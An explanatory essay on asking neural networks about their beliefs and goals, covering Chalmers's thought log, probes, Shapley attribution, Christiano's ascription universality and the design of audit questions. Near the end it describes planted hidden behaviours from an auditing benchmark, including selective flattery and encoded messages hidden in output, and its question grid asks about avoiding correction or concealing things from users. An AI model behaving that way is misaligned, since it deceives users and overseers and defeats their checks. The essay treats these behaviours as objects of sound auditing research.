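# Asking a neural network about its internal attitudes: which questions to ask, what to include, and how to check the answers

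## What it means to ask a network about its attitudes

Neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots, learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, so reading the code does not explain why a network gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such explanations inside the network. Much of it works from the bottom up, tracing which parts of a network respond to which inputs. Another approach uses the terms people use to explain each other's behaviour. A researcher tries to establish what the network believes, aims for and expects by questioning the network itself or a second model that reads its internal states.

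The philosopher David Chalmers calls the attempt to describe AI systems in these terms propositional interpretability. He set it out in a January 2025 draft that includes notes for sections he meant to add. *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a March 2026 article on the AI news site The Decoder, still describes that draft, so no finished version seems to have replaced it.

### Attitudes and concepts

A propositional attitude is a state that combines a proposition, such as that it is raining, with a stance towards it, such as belief, hope or expectation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides these attitudes into two groups by their direction of fit. Beliefs, suspicions and expectations are supposed to match the world, and a belief that doesn't is false. The world is supposed to match desires, wishes and hopes, and a desire that it doesn't match is unsatisfied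 rather than mistaken.

A concept is only part of a proposition. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a sparse autoencoder on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each of the model's internal states as a short list of active features, drawn here from a stock of 34 million. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers thinks that such features could support a log of the concepts active at each moment, though some of them may not be concepts at all. The sycophancy feature found in the same study may be an example, because a model can flatter its user without representing flattery.

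A log of concepts would still leave out most of what a safety researcher wants to know. Chalmers's example is the difference between representing "kill humans" and representing "don't kill humans". Both contain the concepts of killing and of humans, so a list of active concepts might look much the same for either. Knowing which proposition a system represents is not enough either, because the system could believe it or have it as a goal. As The Decoder recounts, Chalmers wants to know whether a system believes that a war is happening or is pursuing one. The article applies the same question to racial bias, where a model may believe that lenders often refuse loans to a particular group or may have that outcome as a goal.

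We can ask a network about its attitudes without assuming that it has a mind. For many purposes, it is enough that the network has states that function as goals and beliefs in the minimal sense that a thermostat's target temperature and current reading do. Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Philosophers disagree about when a system has an attitude and whether there is always a definite fact for a report to get right. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for mapping internal states onto beliefs and desires are too fragile without severe tests of behaviour.

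### Where the attitudes are

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, and in a language model they change with every word.

Human attitudes divide in a similar way. A man may want for months to propose to his partner, even when he isn't thinking about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a standing desire, which becomes occurrent when it plays a role in his decision to propose now. Standing attitudes are also called dispositional. In a network, the occurrent attitudes are those active in the activations at a given moment, while the dispositional ones are stored in the weights and can become active when a suitable input arrives.

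In 2022, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J, an early open language model, the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model continued with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model lost the answer, and restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought it back. Apart from the activations immediately before the output, those in a certain middle layer mattered most. When they altered the weights there, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and recommended flying there to see it. But when a prompt mentioned Rome first and left the name of its tower blank, the edited model did not fill in the Eiffel Tower. The edit clearly changed something stored in the model, but it is much less clear whether it changed a belief about where the tower stands or only a habit of completing one kind of sentence.

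Researchers often use probes in this kind of work. A probe is a small classifier, or a direction in activation space, that a researcher fits to measure one chosen property. A high score shows that the activations carry information about that property, but not that the network uses it.

In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes the network's input or activations to see how the output changes. If the output changes as we would expect from the supposed attitude, that is evidence that the attitude helped produce it.

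Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two in 2023 on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from the activations whether, say, a black tile was on the square e4. They then changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile on that square, and the network's moves became a better fit for a board with a white tile there. This is much stronger evidence that the network represented the board than the probe results alone.

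Such methods are slow to extend, however. Each standard probe covers one proposition that the researcher has already thought of, and fitting it requires cases where the researcher knows the right answer. Such cases are easy to find when the proposition is about a game board, but hard to find when it is about the network's goals. The main attraction of asking in ordinary language is that a question can be about anything language can express, and the answer can mention an attitude the researcher hadn't thought of. But the answer can also be wrong even when it is fluent and plausible.

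### The thought log

Chalmers aims for what he calls a thought log, a running record of a system's propositional attitudes. A second system would produce the log from the computational facts about the first system and any relevant facts about the first system's surroundings. His example, which The Decoder reprints, is a four-line log from a chess program.

| Type of entry | Credence | Content |
|---|---|---|
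| Goal | | The program wins the game |
| Judgement | 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | | The program moves the queen to f8 |
| Action | | The program moves the queen to f8 |

The credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The table's four lines do not include the reason the program adopted the move as a goal. Readers will infer that it did so because it aimed to win and thought the move would probably achieve that. Chalmers would add this link through reason logging, which connects an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. He also proposes mechanism logging, which records the internal machinery responsible for each attitude.

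Lewis (1974) described a forerunner of this format in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means. Part of the solution would be a list of ascriptions, each specifying whether the attitude is a belief or a desire, its degree, its time and its proposition. Each ascription identifies the proposition by a sentence, the sentence's context and its language, which may be Karl's or the investigator's.

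Lewis lets the investigator choose the zero and the unit for degrees of desire freely, as with a temperature scale. If a function u gives the strength of Karl's desires, then a·u + b works just as well for any positive a and any b. So "desires it to degree 0.8" has no meaning until other desires are measured on the same scale, whereas a credence of 0.8 has a meaning by itself. A researcher who asks a network to rate a goal out of ten and gets an eight learns little from that rating alone.

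Lewis listed only beliefs and desires because he hoped every other attitude would turn out to be some pattern of these two, and he was willing to add any that did not. Chalmers is open to a longer list. He also allows for propositions that no sentence of either language expresses. A log would need new notation to record them, and a report in English could at best approximate them.

Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and did not intend a procedure for finding them out. He remarked that a real investigator would have only some of the facts and might run short of endurance, intelligence or memory. Chalmers points out that the task is more realistic with AI systems, since a researcher with full access to a network can read every weight and activation. The researcher would still have to get from those numbers to the log. Chalmers's draft reviews four methods: tracing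 of the kind used on GPT-J, probes, sparse autoencoders, and chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. On The Decoder's reading, none of them produces a continuous record of the attitudes that matter.

### Why a log has to be selective

A complete log of a system's attitudes is impossible even in principle, because there are probably infinitely many of them. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A network that believes that Paris is in France would also believe, at least dispositionally, that Paris is in France or Karl owns a dog, that Paris is in France or Karl owns two dogs, and so on.

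One of the three ways Chalmers suggests to shorten the list is to log only occurrent attitudes. This removes the idle disjunctions, since nothing prompts a network to compute them, but it can also remove attitudes worth knowing about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fred Dretske's view that attitudes can act as structuring causes. For example, a standing desire to quench one's thirst is part of why thirst leads to a drink. A network could have a similar standing aim that only a rare prompt activates, and a log of occurrent attitudes from an ordinary conversation would not show it.

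A researcher can also log only the attitudes that rank highest on some scale of significance. The list can be as short as the researcher likes, provided they can justify the scale and the cut-off.

Chalmers's remaining suggestion is to search or query the system for all attitudes that meet a certain criterion. This comes closest to what someone with a particular purpose needs, but a criterion alone doesn't make the list finite. For example, "everything the network believes about Paris" would still include infinitely many disjunctions. A usable criterion has to exclude attitudes that merely follow from one already on the list.

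Asking a network about its attitudes involves four choices. The first is the inclusion criterion, because without one nobody can tell whether a report is complete. The second is which queries to use, because a poor set will miss whole areas even if every answer is honest.

The inquirer must also choose between asking the network under study for a self-report and asking an activation reader, a second model that takes the network's activations as input and answers questions about them. The case for self-reports resembles a principle that Lewis used for Karl, that a person's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. The human case also offers some support for activation readers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other people can sometimes recognise a person's attitudes better than that person can, especially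 when the truth would be embarrassing.

When we question a language model, it is unclear what "the network" refers to. Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If so, an answer may be right about the attitudes active in that conversation but unreliable about those the same weights would produce in another.

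The last choice is how to word the question. A log entry uses a sentence in a context to specify its proposition, so changing the sentence can change which attitude the question is about. A vague verb can also make it unclear whether the question is about expecting an outcome or aiming at it, which is the distinction that made attitudes worth asking about. Asking the network a question also gives it a new input, which produces new activations.

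### Omissions and invented reasons

A report on a network's attitudes can go wrong by leaving out something that belongs in it, or by containing something that does not. Two standard measures keep these apart. Let I be the set of attitudes that meet the inclusion criterion and R the set of attitudes in the report. Writing |X| for the number of members of a set X, and I ∩ R for the attitudes that belong to both sets,

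recall = |I ∩ R| / |I|

precision = |I ∩ R| / |R|

Recall is the share of includable attitudes that appear in the report, so an omission lowers it. Precision is the share of reported attitudes that are includable, so an invented reason lowers it.

Suppose the criterion includes every attitude that contributed to the chess program's move, and there were eight of these. A report lists six attitudes. Five are among the eight, but the sixth, a belief that the queen on f8 protects the king, did not contribute to the move. Recall is 5/8, or about 0.63, and precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. The sixth entry is an invented reason for the move even if it is true of the board and the program believes it.

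A report can easily score well on precision or recall alone. A report with a single correct entry has a precision of 1 but, in this example, a recall of 1/8. A report that lists every reason a chess commentator could think of may reach a recall of 1 even though most of its entries are invented. The infinity problem has to be solved first because, if I is infinite, every finite report has a recall of zero.

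Both formulas treat all attitudes equally, so a missing main goal affects the result no more than a missing detail. A researcher can correct for this by giving each attitude a weight and adding up the weights instead of counting attitudes, but must then defend the weights.

In practice, precision is easier to estimate than recall. A researcher can test by intervention whether each attitude in a report made a difference to the output. The denominator of recall also includes attitudes missing from the report, which the researcher has to find from another source.

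## Deciding which attitudes belong in the report

An attitude belongs in a report only if the network actually has it, which the ascription test checks, and it is worth reporting, which depends on the inclusion criterion. An attitude or influence can meet just one of these conditions. For example, a network that assesses loan applications may represent that an applicant writes politely, although this has no effect on its decision. Most reports can leave that out. The network may also refuse more people from one postcode without having any belief about that postcode. A report on the refusals should include the postcode, but as a cause rather than a belief.

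### Information and use

An ascription test needs an account of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces most philosophical theories of this to two ideas, information and use.

According to information-based theories, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some neurons in the visual system represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. Teleological theories define the right conditions by the environment in which the system evolved or learned, while others define them by its present environment. Suppose a network learned to assess loans when most people in a certain postcode were poor, and the area has since become wealthy. On a teleological theory, the internal state that this postcode triggers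 may still represent poverty, though now wrongly, whereas on a theory based on present correlations it no longer represents poverty.

According to use-based theories, a state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. So if amplifying a pattern of activations makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. Interventions like this test how the model uses a pattern, whereas probes test what information the pattern carries.

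Chalmers notes that few philosophers now expect either information or use to work alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those, but often leaves several interpretations open. This is a good reason to ask for both kinds of evidence before including an attitude in a report.

### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that a representation in a language model should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

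Some researchers look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of getting honest answers from people don't work on language models. One of these is to pay people for forecasts using the Brier score. Someone who reports a credence of x in a proposition receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, the slope of their expected payment with respect to x is 2(p − x), so they expect to earn the most by reporting x = p. A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money.

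Accuracy means that the beliefs a researcher decodes should mostly be true on questions the model should be able to answer. Researchers ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and only true beliefs do that. But they can test accuracy only with statements whose truth nobody disputes, which excludes "humans have free will" and most forecasts. Among these statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being easy to verify online, so a probe may be detecting one of those instead.

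This happened with the probes that Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained on accuracy alone, using statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of them negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

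Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent with each other and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe the dog is to the left of the cup. The same decoding method should also work on combinations of sentences. A researcher can check all this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Burns and colleagues (2022) used coherence to find beliefs, but their method also proved fragile because too many other properties are coherent in the same way, such as being both true and easy to verify.

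Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across topics. This requirement mainly helps the researcher, because a method that works only for the locations of cities cannot show what a model believes about a job applicant. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction in activation space separating true from false statements differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede cite later work by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions, one that changes with negation and one that tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics.

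The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true, changing the activations that seemed to mark it as true so that they marked it as false, and measuring the probability of each answer. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, we know that "is" should become more likely as the next word. The effect of changing a belief depends on what else is going on in the model. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one will say different things, even though both do better with true beliefs.

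Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four standards and still be what philosophers call acceptance rather than belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A loan officer may accept the income on a form because checking it would cost too much. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to keep the evidence the same, vary the stakes, and see whether the model still treats the statement as true. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are fine-grained enough for this, though a researcher could still use a probe within such an experiment. Instead of attributing a belief, a report can also make the weaker claim that the network treated the income as correct.

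### Testing for a goal

These standards don't carry over to goals. Accuracy in particular doesn't, because a goal isn't mistaken when the world fails to match it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes two definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that suggest another approach. A system desires an outcome P if it tends to act in ways that would produce P, provided its beliefs are correct. It believes P if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires, provided P and its other beliefs are correct.

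The definitions of belief and goal rely on each other, so a single action can't establish a goal. Suppose a user suggests refusing a loan and the network refuses it. The refusal could come from a belief that the applicant will default and a goal of avoiding losses, or from a belief that refusing will please the user and a goal of pleasing them.

A researcher can distinguish between possible goals by changing one of the network's beliefs and seeing which goal its action still serves. For example, if the user says they would prefer an approval, a network that aims to please should now tend to approve, while one that aims to avoid losses should still refuse. This test works only if the network doesn't treat the user's preference as evidence about the applicant. A researcher can also block the way the network has been reaching a result and see whether it finds another.

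Park and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town whose residents were language agents, which are language models with added memory and planning. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little would connect these conversations. Anyone could check this interpretation because the designers had written the goal into the agent's memory in plain English, but a goal that a network acquires in training is stored in its weights without such a description.

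Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede find few attempts to apply this kind of test to desires, and list several further signs. If a system desires P, information that bears on whether P is true tends to capture its attention. An intention is more settled than a desire and somewhat resists reconsideration. The chess program's "goal" of moving its queen to f8 may really be an intention, in which case the program should not abandon it for every slightly better move it finds.

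### Occurrence, significance and influence

The network will have far more attitudes than anyone wants to read about. Four criteria for what to include are worth comparing: every occurrent (currently active) attitude, the most significant attitudes on some scale, every attitude whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold, and everything the system knows that bears on the decision of the person relying on the report.

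Restricting the report to occurrent attitudes makes it finite, but it would still be too long. In the sparse autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues used, around 100 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word). A conversation of a thousand tokens would therefore produce about 100,000 entries, and researchers would still have to assemble these features into attitudes. Many of the features would have had no effect on the output, even though they were active.

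The difficulty with a scale of significance is deciding what it should measure. In Park and colleagues' town, a language model scored the agents' memories for importance, and the agents used those scores to help decide what to do next. But a memory that matters for tomorrow's plan may not explain today's action. A fixed length can also mislead, since a report of the top five reasons will list five whether the network had two or twenty.

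Removal gives significance a definite meaning. Let N be the set of all the factors the researcher is considering, and v(S) the probability of a certain output when only the factors in S are present. A factor i enters the report if removing it changes that probability by more than a threshold t:

|v(N) − v(N without i)| > t

In this invented example, a network refuses a loan with probability 0.90. We assume it has an attitude corresponding to each of seven factors, two of which are records of the same default. The researcher removes the factors one at a time.

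| Factor removed | Fall in the probability of refusal | Enters at 0.10 | Enters at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| The user suggested refusal | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Short credit history | 0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode | 0.06 | No | Yes |
| Tone of the application | 0.01 | No | No |
| First record of the default | 0 | No | No |
| Second record of the default | 0 | No | No |

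A threshold of 0.10 leaves three factors, and lowering it to 0.05 adds the postcode. No threshold above zero would include either record of the default, because each record is enough to produce the whole effect, so removing one makes no difference while the other remains. A report based only on single removals would therefore omit the default, even though removing both records lowers the probability of refusal by 0.30, more than removing any single factor except low income.

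### Sharing the effect between redundant causes

We can deal with this problem using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. We imagine adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each factor with the average amount it adds.

Take the two records and keep the other five factors in place. With neither record, the probability of refusal is 0.60. Adding either one raises it to 0.90, and adding the other leaves it there. The first record therefore adds 0.30 if it comes before the second and nothing if it comes after, so its share is

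½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0 = 0.15

The second record gets 0.15 by the same reasoning. The shares add up to the joint effect of 0.30, and both are now above the 0.10 threshold for including a record in the report.

For n factors, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

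The result depends on how the researcher divides up the factors. If there were four records of the default instead of two, each would get 0.075, and all of them would drop out again at 0.10. A researcher who recognises that the records concern one default can avoid this by treating them as a single factor with an effect of 0.30. This is better here because a reader of the report cares about the default, not how often it was recorded.

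The division above also covers only the two records. The five other effects in the table add up to 0.74, and the records bring the total to 1.04. Removing all seven factors can't lower a probability of 0.90 by 1.04, so some of the factors must depend on each other. For example, the user's suggestion may only matter when income is low. Removing either one would then remove their combined effect, so that effect would appear in the table twice. The shares in a Shapley division among all seven factors could add up to at most 0.90, so at least one figure would have to fall, and the short credit history, at 0.12, could end up below the threshold.

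An exact division requires the value of v for every combination of factors. Seven factors have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which is manageable, but twenty have more than a million. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, faced the same rapid growth in combinations when they searched for working parts inside networks with at most five neurons in each hidden layer, and they had to leave out the largest candidates.

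Testing only pairs requires far fewer tests, with 21 for seven factors and 190 for twenty. It would detect a default that appears in two records but not one that appears in three, because removing any two would still leave one. One could also sample orders at random. In the loan example, a record gets a credit of either 0.30 or nothing in each order, so the standard error of its average after 100 orders is 0.015. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.15 from a threshold of 0.10.

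### What the judge would want to know

Suppose, in the same invented example, that the network also represents that the applicant has since repaid the debt, and that this has no effect on its decision. Every criterion based on influence would leave the repayment out of the report, but a loan officer deciding whether to uphold the refusal would want to know about it. For a judge who will act on the report, the natural criterion is to include everything the network represents that is relevant to the decision.

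The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make a more general version of this precise. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he considered whether the answers from schemes such as debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge, can keep up with a powerful computation. He called the property he was looking for ascription universality. The post *Nuances with ascription universality* describes it as a formalisation of honesty, in which what a system explicitly says it believes contains as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it.

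Let C be a computation, such as the loan network, and A a system that answers questions, such as an activation reader. We find out what A believes by asking it. We consider every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C. We might treat its outputs as answers in some code, assume that it has a goal and work out what it must believe, or look at how its behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, we can say that it knows the number is prime.

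Now let E stand for the judge's expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for those that one of these methods ascribes to C. A's beliefs dominate C's, from the judge's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X with a bounded range and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of expectations. In other words, whatever the judge learns about the two sets, they will still expect A's estimates to be right on average. Suppose A puts the applicant's chance of default at 0.3 and some interpretation of the network puts it at 0.8. A judge for whom A is dominant would stay at about 0.3, because they would expect A to have taken account of whatever lay behind the higher figure.

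A[C] is a version of A matched to C, and preferably only slightly more powerful than C. It may have access to C's weights and activations. The family A[·] is ascription universal if, for every computation C, A[C] dominates C under every reasonable method of ascription. The inclusion criterion is weaker because it covers only a single network and only the quantities that matter for the judge's decision.

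Even this narrower property is hard to verify. Christiano has no definition of a reasonable method of ascription, beyond the idea that the method shouldn't do the hard work itself. He imagines a computation that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people inside. We could ascribe to the computation many beliefs about them, but deriving facts about people from facts about atoms takes a lot of work, and it is unclear whether the simulation or its interpreter has done that work.

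Dominance also depends on the judge. If the judge knows something that A doesn't, A fails, so a system can be universal for one judge and not for another. Christiano considered this a flaw and hoped someone would find a better definition.

Networks may also rely on methods that work but nobody can explain. A would have to learn to trust such a method from its record of success and find out how its internal quantities correspond to things in the world. Christiano was cautiously optimistic that this is possible in principle, but did not think any of the practical schemes he listed would be universal without further mechanisms.

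The main difficulty for an inquirer is that checking for dominance requires knowing what the network knows, which the report was supposed to tell them. Finding one fact that the network clearly has and the report lacks is enough to show a failure, but no number of successful checks can show that nothing is missing.

### Whether there is one right set of attitudes

All four criteria assume that there is a definite set of attitudes to choose from. W. V. Quine, and later Donald Davidson, argued that several incompatible interpretations of a person may fit all the evidence equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this objection to Chalmers's thought log. It considers the interpretivist view that a system's attitudes are those that make the best rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If two incompatible sets do this equally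 well, there is no single sequence of beliefs and goals to recover, and the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find good reasons for constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

In Christiano's example, we can interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules of chess, or as trying to look like a human player and infer what it believes a human would do. He accepts that there may be no unique answer even to what a person really believes, so his definition covers every reasonable ascription instead of picking one.

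One reply is that facts about a network's internals narrow the choice. Chalmers points out that Davidson allowed his interpreter only behavioural evidence, whereas Lewis allowed all the physical facts. A chess program that tries to look human should be predicting human moves somewhere in its activations, and altering those predictions should change its play. If the activations contain no such predictions, the interpretation is doubtful even if it fits every move so far. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic still, arguing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how well a proposed explanation fits the model is therefore well defined.

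Experiments by Méloux and colleagues suggest that access to a network's internals may not be enough. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way, such as by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". They listed every part of the network that could compute XOR alone, then every consistent way of interpreting the neurons in that part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts with an average of about 536 interpretations each, and most of these explanations were incompatible with one another. When they repeated this kind of search on other small networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.

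However, these explanations describe algorithms, and two different algorithms could implement the same belief. The networks also performed very simple tasks. When the researchers trained them on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, which may rule out many more interpretations, but nobody has shown that only one remains. The results are a good reason not to assume that full access to a network settles what it believes, but they don't show that the question has no answer.

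The other reply is that stating a purpose can settle which criterion to use. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the system. For an engineer who wants to know why the loan network refuses so many people, a threshold of 0.10 may be fine. An auditor looking for discrimination can't use that threshold, because a postcode can stand in for race, and even an effect of 0.06 may affect thousands of applicants. The engineer and the auditor agree on the facts about the network but disagree about what to include because their purposes differ.

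A user's purpose determines whether the difference between two incompatible sets of attitudes matters, though not which set is true. If the user of a chess program only wants to predict its next move in ordinary positions, either interpretation may be good enough. A user who wants to know what the program will do when the winning move is one no human would play will get different predictions from the two interpretations, and can test them on such a position. When no available test separates two interpretations, a report can list the attitudes they share and mark the others as dependent on the interpretation.

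## Choosing a set of questions that covers the ground

An inclusion criterion settles what the report should contain, but the answers also depend on what the researcher asks. With specific questions, researchers only learn about the things they thought to ask about. Someone who suspects that the loan network discriminates by postcode will ask about postcodes, and won't learn that it also marks down applications sent at night. An open question such as "Why did you refuse this application?" avoids this limit, but it lets the network select which reasons to give, and it may report those that are easiest to put into words or that sound best.

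Researchers can ask every network the same fixed list of questions. This lets them compare networks and get an explicit answer on each topic. If a network's answer to an open question doesn't mention postcodes, for example, researchers can't tell whether postcodes had no influence or the network left them out. A "no" to a direct question about postcodes may be wrong, but researchers can test it.

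Open questions with follow-ups are better at revealing unexpected attitudes. But interviewers tend to follow up on whatever the first answer mentioned, so an attitude that doesn't come up early may never come up. Two interviewers can also produce quite different reports on the same network.

A language model can write hundreds of questions in a few minutes, which makes it an easy way to get variety. But if it writes mostly about the dangers people usually discuss, they may cover fewer topics than you would expect from so many questions. Adaptive questioning, which uses each answer to choose the next question, can take far fewer questions than a fixed list, but one wrong answer early on can lead to the wrong choice of every later question.

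### Building a fixed list from a grid

Gaps are hard to notice in a list of questions written from memory, but a grid makes some of them visible. Lewis's format for a log entry specifies the type of attitude, its time and its proposition, so a researcher can build a grid by combining types of attitude with subjects and times, then write at least one question for every combination.

For the loan network, the types might be belief, supposition, goal and intention. Chalmers lists supposition separately because we often suppose something only to see what would follow. A network may suppose that the applicant loses their job, to check whether they could still repay, and it would be wrong to report this as a belief. The table has some invented questions about the moment of decision.

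| Attitude | About the applicant | About the user | About the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Did you take the stated income to be correct? | Did you think the user wanted a refusal? | Did you think anyone was testing you? |
| Supposition | Did you consider what would happen if the applicant lost their job? | Did you consider how the user would react to an approval? | Did you consider what would happen if you were wrong? |
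| Goal | Were you trying to get a particular result for the applicant? | Were you trying to please the user? | Were you trying to avoid correction? |
| Intention | Had you settled on a refusal before you reached the end of the form? | Had you decided to keep anything from the user? | Had you decided to treat later applications the same way? |

If we add the lender's rules as a fourth subject and ask about three stages (reading the form, deciding, and explaining the decision), the grid has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cells. The stage is when the network had the attitude, not the time the attitude is about. We need to record it because a belief that the network formed only while explaining its decision can't have been a reason for that decision.

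Each cell still contains infinitely many propositions, so one question per cell is only a sample. The inclusion criterion can help decide where to ask more. An auditor looking for discrimination would split the applicant's column into postcode, name, age and so on. The questions for each cell can also end with an open one, such as whether the network believed anything else about the applicant that affected its decision.

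### What a grid misses

A grid of questions shows which cells are empty, but not which rows or columns are missing. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Hardly anyone would think to include a column for two of these behaviours. In one, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. In the other, it hides encoded messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, but only when it believes it is producing synthetic data.

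The second example also depends on the situation, which the grid doesn't include. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model acting as auditor judges another model's answers to a set of separate questions. The auditor is warned that many implanted behaviours appear only in certain kinds of task, so answers to auditing questions can't display them. A researcher could add situations as a fourth dimension, but ten situations would turn 48 questions into 480, and the researcher would still have to think of the right ten.

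Other contents are hard to ask about because we have no words for them. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse's map-like representation of places. A sentence can state one fact from such a map, but not the whole map. A loan network might group applicants by a mixture of features that English has no name for, and then we cannot complete the question "Did you believe that the applicant was …?" The researcher could instead show the network twenty other applications and ask which resemble this one in the respect that mattered. The choices may reveal that there is a category and which cases belong to it, though not what it means. A model that describes activations without being given a question might also mention something nobody listed, but its description would still have to be in words.

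Belief and desire may also be the wrong categories to ask about. Chalmers expects that we may have to replace them with more precise ones to explain AI systems well. If so, a network could correctly answer "no" to both "Did you believe it?" and "Did you want it?" while having some other attitude to the same proposition.

### A broad set and a deep set

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed training a language model on one set of questions about itself, whose answers researchers can check, and then asking it a second set whose answers nobody can check. They were looking for evidence of states that might matter morally, such as pain or desires, but thought that the models of 2023 mostly repeated what people say about themselves.

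The checkable questions include whether the model can access the internet, whether it wrote a given text, how accurate it is on a topic, and which part of the input most influenced its answer. Some answers are easy to check, while checking others depends on progress in interpretability. Perez and Long propose leaving whole categories of question out of the training and testing the model on them afterwards. If it did well on these unfamiliar categories, there would be some reason to hope that its answers about desires were informative too. Questions with known answers are worth including even without such training, since a network that gets them wrong is unlikely to answer the rest reliably.

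Perez and Long give 34 examples of questions whose answers can't be checked. Ten are about preferences and desires, seven about pleasant and unpleasant states, and six about consciousness, while the other eleven are more open-ended. The examples include whether the model has ever continued an activity that no longer served any objective, and whether it cares which of two possible futures comes about. One open-ended question is what the model would like to talk about, to see whether it brings up its own experience. Perez and Long would also ask leading questions in opposite directions ("You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?") and follow up with "How do you know that?"

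Some questions are unsuitable because probably no AI system can answer them reliably, such as "What do you feel when you are off?" It is less clear whether a model can reliably report what it felt at a question 1,000 turns earlier in the conversation. For other questions, the right answer may be that the model doesn't know or doesn't understand the question, so the list should allow that answer instead of forcing the model to guess "yes" or "no".

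Compared with the grid, this set covers desires well but hardly covers beliefs. Most of its questions are about the system in general rather than what was active at a particular moment. The set suits an inquiry into moral status but would do little to explain why a network rejected a loan application.

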